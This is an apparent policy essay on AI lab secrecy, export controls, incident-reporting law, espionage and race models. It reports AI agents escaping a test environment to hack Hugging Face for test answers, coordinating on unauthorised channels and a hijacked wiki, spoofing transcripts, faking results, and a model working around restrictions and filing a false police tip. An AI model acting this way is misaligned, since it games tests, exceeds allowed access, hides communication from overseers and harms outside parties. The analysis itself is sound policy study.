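The export rules already let researchers submit their work for voluntary government review. If they then release it in line with the government's response, the work still counts as intended for publication. The NSA's 1981 scheme was similar, except that researchers could ignore the agency's advice without losing any legal exemption.

A 2026 proposal would go much further. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how governments could check compliance with an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. He lists 28 possible methods, including having inspectors review papers in monitored fields before publication and requiring researchers to register their plans before they begin. In his rough ranking of the methods for known AI developers, registration comes slightly ahead of review, but both come behind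 automatic checks of the developers' code and full-time auditors in their offices. The American biosecurity board reached a similar conclusion about review before publication in 2012, when it found that it had seen the bird flu papers too late.

Scher wants to stop dangerous research everywhere, including in America, so his proposal is not meant to protect one country's lead. But reviewers would see unpublished ideas from every country involved, which would give intelligence services a strong incentive to place someone among them. Scher acknowledges that the choice of inspectors affects security.

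He also gives a reason to doubt that any government could enforce such rules everywhere. He cites an earlier analysis of two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic improvements used in them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Inspectors could watch the large labs, but they would struggle to find every small group with that much equipment.

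### Restrictions from Beijing

Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote in July that China was apparently also considering export restrictions on its AI technology, including models with publicly released weights. At about the same time, the United States seemed likely to add more Chinese technology companies to its Entity List.

Restrictions like these could hurt outside safety researchers more than they hurt American labs. A university team that can't look inside Claude or read its full reasoning can do both with DeepSeek's R1. Beijing can't recall copies people have already downloaded, but alignment research on old models becomes less useful as new ones behave differently. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave other countries at a disadvantage (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions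 unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

### Do the rules discourage lawful research?

Anthropic's shutdown in June is the clearest case of a control stopping work that the law allowed. The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. This was a practical problem and doesn't show that researchers became more timid.

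Some people expected export controls and secrecy laws to restrict what safety researchers may share. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). Labs might respond by making their models worse at finding software flaws, which would hurt the people who repair them. An anonymous legal expert quoted by Bloomberg Government worried that labs would become less willing to let the government test their models, since the government might use the results against them. Yoo found that the world's leading AI safety institutes were uneasy, and delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked Washington to inform them earlier if it planned similar steps again.

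In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let Britain's institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American organisations had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. The June order was no longer in force. Fear of another order could explain the decision, but Anthropic had not given a reason. British officials saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American companies. However, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before, which suggests that the law did not prevent it from testing American models.

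Just Security cites a study of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences. It found that 38% had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, and that 72% of China-educated AI researchers worked at American institutions. The older deemed-export rules evidently hadn't driven them away. But these figures cover AI researchers in general and predate the June order, so they can't show whether the order has made foreign researchers less willing to join American safety teams, or labs less willing to hire them.

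## What do incident reports leave out?

Export controls can stop a lab from sharing what it knows, while incident-reporting laws require it to tell a government when something has gone badly wrong. In 2026 these laws gave the public almost no information. Most of what is publicly known about what happened that year came from the labs and from outsiders who discovered the incidents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have cited espionage as its reason for leaving out or delaying details.

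### What an intruder could use

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the fullest official list of what belongs in an incident report. Under its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a lab reports when the incident began and ended, whom it harmed, which model was involved, what chain of events led to the harm, and what the lab has done about it. Later the lab adds a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguard that failed. It also reports connected patterns, such as near misses.

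An intruder would learn little from the dates or the victim's name. The chain of events is more useful, because a lab can't explain how an agent moved between machines without revealing how they connect. Logs show what the lab records, and therefore what it doesn't. The root cause analysis identifies a weak safeguard and may include the inputs that defeated it.

Fixing the flaw removes some of the danger of publishing a report, but a company doesn't redesign its network after every incident, so a description of the layout can stay useful to attackers for years. An agent's logs may also contain the raw chain of thought that labs hide from their customers.

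Outside researchers want some of the same details. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions that OpenAI's first statement about the Hugging Face incident left open, several of which come from the researcher Stephen Casper. A precise answer to the question about the features of the closed test environment could help an attacker. Most of the other answers would be of almost no use to a spy, such as what incentives the agents had, whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before, how long it took to notice the breach, and how soon it told the victim. Those answers would mostly show how careful the company had been. Fear of espionage can therefore justify cutting parts of an incident report, but it is a poor reason for keeping quiet about the incident.

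### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for those reports. Companies sign the code to show that they comply with the act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
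|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| What a lab must report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds | Serious incidents, including cyberattacks and theft of weights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
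| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority | A state office; for the 24-hour notice, the police or another suitable authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the first report contains | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same | The harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the lab's response |
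| What the public gets | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2028 | The code does not require the lab to publish the report |

The American definition is narrow. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. One of these is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that results in death or injury. If a foreign state copied the weights of a lab's best model, the lab would not have to tell California unless someone was hurt. Arnold and Llerena think the laws should cover model theft even without harm. The European code already does, and gives the lab five days to report it.

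California's emergency services office can't release incident reports in response to public records requests. It may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters (2025) reported that even these readers may get a version with the trade secrets removed. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also exempts reports from disclosure, but lets officials decide how much weight to give those risks.

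Both states let a lab make its own cuts to its public safety framework and its public reports on new models. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) shows that New York copied California's conditions. The lab must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the cut, and keep the full text for five years. A lab that cut a passage because of foreign spies would normally have to cite national security or cybersecurity. These descriptions could become some of the best evidence of how often labs remove information because of espionage. The EU code lets labs remove material from their published summaries to protect safeguards and sensitive commercial information, but does not mention national security.

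California keeps its incident reports more secret than seems necessary, since a spy who obtained a date and a short description would learn very little. A better argument for confidentiality is that companies may admit more if they don't expect their words to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. And if labs did send in detailed reports, the office that held them all would be a tempting target for spies.

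### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. During an internal test of their hacking abilities, the agents had left a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

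Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. He also said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

California's law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the emergency services office, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena had thought this likely. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They point out that this test is circular, because officials often need an investigation to find out whether a model was deceptive, and the report should prompt that investigation.

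The law also reflects an older idea that the danger comes after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended incident reporting to monitor released AI, but OpenAI's agents did their damage before release. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but those are also confidential.

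OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, but European lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required it to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably was not, because the act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

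OpenAI then published far more than California would have required. Its 37-page technical report came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, together with a 91-page investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist had worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, without payment. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives their main figures. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board it had not authorised, and 700 joined the attack. The investigators classed 7% of the transcripts they examined as spoofed, so even a complete set of logs would not have been fully reliable.

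OpenAI cut little from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report states that, except where its text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. In a passage that a reader quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the report, an agent refuses to take part in the attack, and the published text leaves out the name of an account. Any security team would have made that cut, whether or not it was worried about China.

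METR's November assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, had most of its best evidence cut. Intruders would be more interested in a real breakout and competitors in how fast a lab's research is moving, so the heavier cuts fell on what competitors want. The comparison covers only two companies, and OpenAI had several weeks to repair its faults before it published, but the difference fits commercial rivalry better than fear of intruders.

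### What the investigators did not examine

OpenAI restricted the outside investigation mainly by limiting the period it covered. Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, when many of the key events took place. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. Both periods ended before OpenAI told the public anything.

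The investigators studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Readers depend mostly on OpenAI's own report to learn why the safeguards failed and what the company did in the following days. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. But the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI are who should have noticed the attack and how quickly the company reacted. A reader on LessWrong objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the access given to the NTSB, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

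METR, whose president also gave the Senate written testimony about the incident, wanted more information too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. The risk of espionage is a much more serious objection here, because labs guard their training data closely and every investigator who sees it is another person a foreign service could approach.

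European regulators also had doubts about the labs' accounts. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office had questioned OpenAI about Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient.

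### The wiki that nobody was watching

OpenAI was slower to disclose another incident. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found them. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, but Reuters established that the company's leadership had known for weeks. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the European Commission later confirmed receiving a report but would not say when.

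Fear of spies is a very weak explanation for those weeks of silence. The agents had written their messages on someone else's website, so OpenAI's silence could not keep them secret. OpenAI may have needed time to work out what had happened, and since the agents had stolen nothing and done no measurable damage, it may have thought it had no duty to report. But it had also failed for months to notice its agents talking to each other on that website, which few companies would be quick to announce.

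OpenAI called the incident a case of misalignment and promised a framework for disclosing such events. In a useful framework, the company would state whether it will report misbehaviour that does no damage, since those are the cases it can learn from before anyone gets hurt.

### Anthropic and the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's incidents at the three outside organisations happened during security exercises. In a September follow-up, Anthropic described Claude's actions as misaligned and released one transcript so that others could build on its analysis. A transcript is the sort of log that an intruder might study. Anthropic could check it for secrets first, but the release shows that a lab can choose to publish raw evidence from an incident.

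On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and the company's own work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

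In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The police were right to complain, but the word "detecting" matters because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. At least part of the two months was therefore a failure of monitoring, not a decision to keep a secret. OpenAI also failed at first to notice the attack on Hugging Face and the occupation of the wiki. Labs leave some things out of incident reports because they don't know about them.

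Once Anthropic knew, it could have warned the police without revealing anything about its systems. They needed to know only that a particular tip was false and had come from an AI model. The technical account could have waited until the company finished its investigation. No American reporting law seems to have required even this warning, because the tip injured nobody and had little to do with catastrophe.

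### Liability, embarrassment and crash data

Bot Mutiny lists a lawsuit in connection with the Hugging Face attack, and a frank analysis of which safeguard failed could help future plaintiffs. The Commission has tried to reduce this worry. It published a reporting template in November 2025 and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incomplete information.

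OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This suggests that OpenAI isn't determined to hide its failures, though it had already suffered most of the bad publicity, and a stricter law would make its competitors disclose their failures too.

The self-driving car companies studied in *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus et al., 2025) guard their crash data for competitive reasons, in an industry where foreign spies matter less than in AI. The researchers interviewed twelve employees who worked with records of crashes and near misses. The employees said that the data were expensive to collect and prepare, and that even sharing them between teams in the same company could become political.

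Like a car company with crash recordings, an AI lab has a competitive reason to keep its logs private, because thousands of examples of agents misbehaving would help a competitor train a better monitor or a more reliable agent. The lab can also reasonably cut some details for security, since its logs may show the inside of its own network, while a crash recording mostly shows a public road.

If a lab knows about an incident but waits weeks to say that it happened, the more likely reasons are embarrassment, fear of lawsuits, and wanting to understand the incident before talking about it. The value of the data and the danger of spies don't explain the wait, because a two-sentence announcement contains no data a competitor could train on and no details an intruder could use.

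## Does secrecy work, and does it make an AI race safer?

Commercial rivalry may explain much of the labs' secrecy, but secrecy can still keep knowledge from a foreign state. Its defenders think this makes everyone safer, because a country that is well ahead has time to be careful. Its critics think that rivals find out anyway, and that secrecy mainly hides mistakes from the people who could have caught them.

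### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for strict security at AI labs in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected American labs to develop algorithms that would help them as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power, and he argued that the American lead would disappear if China stole them.

He wanted to keep that lead mainly because it would give the leading country more time to work on safety. Once AI can do AI research by itself, he argued, progress may become very fast and very dangerous. A country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months on alignment research at the critical moment, while one only a month or two ahead would have "no room at all to get safety right". He most feared the theft of the weights of a model that could automate research, because China could run copies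 of it at once, and both countries would then keep racing and skip precautions.

Aschenbrenner accepted that strict security would slow the labs down, perhaps by 10%. No lab wants to adopt it alone, because its competitors would overtake it, but he thought the country would gain if every lab did. He would rather America work at 90% of full speed and keep its secrets than work at full speed and have everything stolen. He gave trading firms as an example of secrecy working. People at these firms told him that an hour's conversation could give away their firm's whole advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets.

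Trading firms, though, usually keep secrets from competitors rather than intelligence services. Aschenbrenner himself cited a security expert's estimate that even after a crash security programme by private labs, China could probably still steal an advanced model's weights if it made the theft its top priority. He concluded that the government would have to help labs protect the weights.

His argument also assumes that the leader will use its lead to work on safety. A lab that is a year ahead of China but only a month ahead of another American lab can't pause for six months without falling behind that lab, however well it guards its secrets. The American lead over China may also be small already. Some estimates in late 2026 put Chinese models about 90 days behind, which is much closer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to his good one. He could fairly reply that the labs never adopted the security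 he asked for.

Most of the secrets he wanted to protect are ways of making models more capable. His argument for hiding them also applies to safety techniques that improve a model's abilities, but it doesn't automatically extend to safety tests or incident reports.

### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, used to think openness was dangerous. He expected it to cause an intense race whose winner would cut corners on safety or use AI to seize power. By 2025, when he published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he had come to the opposite view.

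He now thought the race was happening anyway and that rivals were already going about as fast as they could, so announcing a milestone would not speed them up much. He also thought the Chinese government would find out whether or not the American public did. He decided he had underrated the danger of a few people gaining enormous power. He had once thought it enough for good people to build the technology first, but now expected even good people to be tempted. Finally, he decided his view of openness had been too simple, because a lab could guard its weights while telling the public what its models can do and letting scientists study them.

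Kokotajlo guessed that labs usually have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. He expected them to wait longer once their models could automate research. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the world's most powerful AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak information.

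Engineers can find and fix most faults in a model when it misbehaves, but this is a bad way to look for the most dangerous faults, because a model that is trying to hide a fault will behave well while they are watching. Kokotajlo estimated that openness would put ten to a thousand times more brainpower into studying the models and criticising the labs' safety arguments.

He also described how fear of espionage could silence critics inside a lab. The lab's leaders might ask the president for help keeping the technology from China. If an employee later went public with a safety problem, the president would be inclined to see that employee as a traitor.

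Events in 2026 fit parts of this forecast. The public could not see most of METR's best evidence on the speed of Anthropic's research. But Anthropic revealed that it had a stronger model it did not plan to release, which is the kind of fact Kokotajlo expected labs to hide.

He thought people exaggerate what China would gain from openness. If a lab published its safety arguments and internal test scores, he thought, China would already know most of the information from spying or be unable to use it to go faster. He is probably right about the arguments, since a lab can explain well why a model is safe without explaining how to build it. Test scores are more useful to a rival, because they show what is possible.

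Publishing a lab's best internal scores would also help other companies. Its American competitors would learn months early what they could aim for, and could use the news to raise money. Kokotajlo's reply that everyone is already racing as fast as they can is convincing for a company that is spending all it can, but less so for one whose investors still have doubts.

A reader of the essay also objected that whoever chooses an AI's goals will hold the power whether or not the public is watching. If so, openness would do less to spread power than Kokotajlo hoped, but outsiders could still catch a lab's mistakes.

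### What the physicists managed to hide

Both men use the atomic bomb to support their arguments. Aschenbrenner cites a secret that physicists kept from Germany, and Kokotajlo cites the secrets that America failed to keep from the Soviet Union.

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how the physicists began by censoring themselves. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in Britain, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and told very few people. His secrecy worked for years because almost nobody else was thinking about the idea. In January 1939, physicists learned that a German chemist had split the uranium atom. Within about a week of one another, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard persuaded Fermi to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in *Nature*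 in March and April. A week after the second paper, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

Szilard had more success keeping results on graphite secret. Graphite can slow neutrons enough to keep a reactor running, and in late 1940 he talked a furious Fermi out of publishing new measurements that made it look promising. Early in 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Aschenbrenner argues that Bothe could have corrected his mistake if he had seen Fermi's figures, and that the mistake doomed the German bomb.

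Newer research casts doubt on this story. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) re-examines wartime documents and finds that scientists on both sides used a wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons. According to a summary in EPJ Plus, tests in January 1941 discouraged Fermi as much as Bothe. Graphite became practical in America only after a petroleum coke from Pennsylvania was found, later that year, to contain very little boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons. Bothe's graphite contained more boron than any that Fermi had considered. Fermi's paper might have encouraged the Germans to look for purer graphite, but they would still have needed to find a source.

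Rivals missed other results even though they were published. Soviet scientists published graphite's useful properties in an American journal in 1940, apparently without the Germans noticing. In the same year, American scientists published the discovery of neptunium, a step towards plutonium. The Soviets paid attention to that paper only three years later, when their spies told them about plutonium. AI labs can't count on being overlooked, since an intelligence service can now have AI read every paper.

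Secrecy also gave the Soviets a clue. In 1940 they noticed that well-known physicists had stopped publishing, and realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible at all. Governments hesitated to pay for an enormous project that might fail, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme both when it learned of the Western efforts and after Hiroshima. In a historical article, the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, calls the bombing "the great disclosure". AI labs can't release a product or sell a model without revealing that it is feasible.

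Secrecy also kept America racing against a rival that had dropped out. According to a timeline in Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*, Hitler decided against an atomic programme in June 1942 for practical reasons. The Americans didn't know this and did most of their spending on the bomb after that date. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

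### The Smyth Report and the spies

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had asked the physicist Henry Smyth to write it. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Smyth Report tried to balance the public's right to know against secrecy. Groves also had a practical reason to publish, because thousands of scientists were about to go home and talk, and the report would show them clearly what they could discuss and what could send them to prison.

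The report explained in general terms how to separate uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. It left out implosion, the method of squeezing a ball of plutonium until it explodes. Groves thought the technical details were the real secrets and that anyone could work out the rest from the newspapers. His critics replied that the outline would save a rival time by showing which approaches had worked. Soviet spies had already supplied most of the outline, so it helped the Soviets less than it would have helped others, but it confirmed that the spies were right.

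Officials drew attention to a sentence in the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, by removing it. The first printing mentioned that by-products of fission had almost stopped the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, from working. The next edition left this out, but Soviet readers compared the two and included the sentence in their translation. An AI lab takes the same risk if it removes a passage from a risk report it has already published.

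Soviet intelligence received about 10,000 pages on the bomb from spies who made up less than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's workers. Two of them separately supplied the design for the implosion bomb, which reassured Moscow that it was not a trick. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of that design. Ord reports that historians often credit the spies with saving the Soviet Union one to two years. Some estimates are closer to three, but nobody can be sure because Soviet scientists spent so much time checking the stolen material.

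The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding. Kokotajlo notes that Stalin ended up knowing more about the project than Congress did. Groves later explained that his security staff had concentrated more on preventing careless talk than on finding disloyal employees. An AI lab that worries mainly about journalists and competitors could also pay too little attention to disloyal employees.

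Ord expects that even with security as strict as at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, an AI project's key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after their discovery. This estimate is awkward for Aschenbrenner. It means the project's researchers can't leave safety until the end and count on a long lead to finish it. The comparison with Los Alamos may be too pessimistic, because the Soviet Union could recruit from many communist sympathisers in the West. But even if the ideas took two years to leak, a lab would have to do its safety work alongside its other research.

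The Manhattan Project's scientists also had to work out in secret whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and they were right. Kokotajlo expects an AI project to face similar arguments with less to calculate from, because nobody can use the laws of physics to predict which goals a model will learn in training.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

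Economists and philosophers have also studied races like this with mathematical models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between zero and a maximum. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins.

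The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* measures enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate what each team would do if it responded as well as possible to the others, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

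| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the middle column, the race gets more dangerous as the teams learn more. Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability is 1.5 and the other's is 1.2. If the leader takes full precautions, its rival can overtake it by taking fewer. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, and runs a 70% risk of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could be completely safe. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too.

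The right-hand column shows an exception, where teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only about themselves. This happens when enmity is low and precautions slow a team down a lot compared with the differences in capability.

This model supports Aschenbrenner on one point. A spy who steals a lab's methods shrinks its lead, and a small lead is dangerous when both sides know about it. But the dangerous information in the model is about how capable each team is. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider what happens when a team publishes a way to make AI safer. They do warn in a footnote that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

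### What changes when luck matters

Real research is less predictable than a race the best team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states in a similar contest but let the weaker one win by luck. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*m k*₁) / (e^(*m k*₁) + e^(*m k*₂)).

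The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state that is half a point ahead wins 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and 95% of the time when *m* is 6. As *m* grows, its chance of winning approaches the certainty in the earlier model.

When information about capabilities is public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, because the weaker one has little hope of winning and the stronger one has little fear of losing. States that discover they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. In a very decisive race, this second effect is stronger than the first, so disaster is more likely with public information than with private information. In a less decisive race, disaster is less likely with public information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is high, the switch comes when decisiveness (*m*) is about 6.

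They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that America was far behind. The Americans built missiles as fast as they could, and by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. But Sputnik, a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead, started another. These examples show how the mechanism could work, though other facts about the Cold War could also explain these races.

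How safe it is to publish news of AI's abilities therefore depends on how decisive the AI race has become. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Many forecasters now expect it within a few years, and labs are much better at predicting what they will gain from more computing power. By the paper's reasoning, publishing evidence that Chinese and American labs are nearly level is probably more dangerous now than it was then. The same would apply to METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving, but much less to a paper on detecting deception.

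The paper also considers races in which both sides' precautions matter, not only the winner's, for example because both run risky tests. Each state then takes fewer precautions, since part of the benefit goes to its rival. An AI race is probably like this, because an accident in a Chinese lab could hurt Americans whoever is ahead.

Both models assume a fixed trade-off in which each extra unit of precaution reduces a lab's speed by one unit. A published safety technique could let every lab take the same precautions with less delay. Some labs might use the time gained to go faster, but others would take precautions that would previously have slowed them too much. The models don't estimate the size of this benefit, so their results on the dangers of information are a weak argument against publishing alignment research.

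Other work suggests that a bigger lead is not always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states use a technology before they have made it safe, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits until it has caught up. A bitterly hostile one that is far behind may take the risk earlier because it has no other chance. Keeping everything secret may also prevent a leader from trading knowledge for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard sometimes agrees not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries.

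### Whom does withholding delay?

A lab that withholds something delays everyone who can't get it another way. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this effect for labs deciding whether to release an AI model's weights openly. Capable adversaries can steal the weights, copy the model through distillation or build their own. Ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, often can't do any of these, so secrecy may delay them longer than it delays the adversaries.

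Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per year of getting an adequate substitute. In the main example, which uses illustrative numbers, adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to get one and defenders about 1.43. After a year of secrecy, an adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender 50%. Releasing the model from the start would therefore add 39% of its full value to the adversary at that date and 50% to the defender.

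The answer reverses if defenders are faster. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries gain about 3.7 times as much from release as defenders do. Even where defenders gain more, release can still be wrong if the model is much more useful for attack, or if release gives it to many amateurs who could never have built or stolen it. In the main example, the best policy is to give selected defenders early access and then release the model to everyone, with safeguards. But other policies are best under different assumptions, so the example can't show what a real lab should do.

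Asking who else could get the knowledge, and how soon, also works for safety findings. Commey's result for a state that already has a substitute applies to them too. In that case, withholding a finding deprives defenders but not the state, and only the harm that other people might do with it can justify withholding it.

Amateurs could misuse only some safety work. Anyone can try a published trick for getting past a model's refusals, but few people could use a method for training an honest model, because that takes chips and engineers. The same requirements limit who benefits from the method. Other large labs, including Chinese ones, can use it soonest, while university researchers are more likely to test it on small models and find its flaws.

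An early warning helps defenders only if they act before the adversary does. A year's head start may achieve little if they are slow and the adversary is fast, and in one of Commey's examples it works only 11% of the time. A lab that privately warns others about a fault should therefore ask how quickly they can fix it when deciding how long a head start to give them.

### Publish or withhold?

A lab can weigh these considerations by comparing the expected harm and benefit of publishing a result. The expected harm is the chance that the rival state lacks the result, multiplied by the harm the state could do with it. The expected benefit is the chance that other labs lack the result, multiplied by the harm from the accidents it would help them avoid. The lab should publish if the expected benefit is larger.

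The numbers below are invented. They measure harm in points, and one point means the same amount of harm throughout.

| Finding | Cost of publishing | Saving from publishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to detect lying inside a model | 40% × 20 = 8 | 70% × 30 = 21 | Publish |
| A training method that makes models more honest and much better at programming | 60% × 60 = 36 | 50% × 30 = 15 | Withhold |
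| The same training method, after spies have probably stolen it | 20% × 60 = 12 | 50% × 30 = 15 | Publish |
| A gap in a lab's monitoring, still open | 80% × 50 = 40 | 90% × 5 = 4.5 | Withhold |
| The same gap, after the lab has closed it | 80% × 2 = 1.6 | 90% × 5 = 4.5 | Publish |

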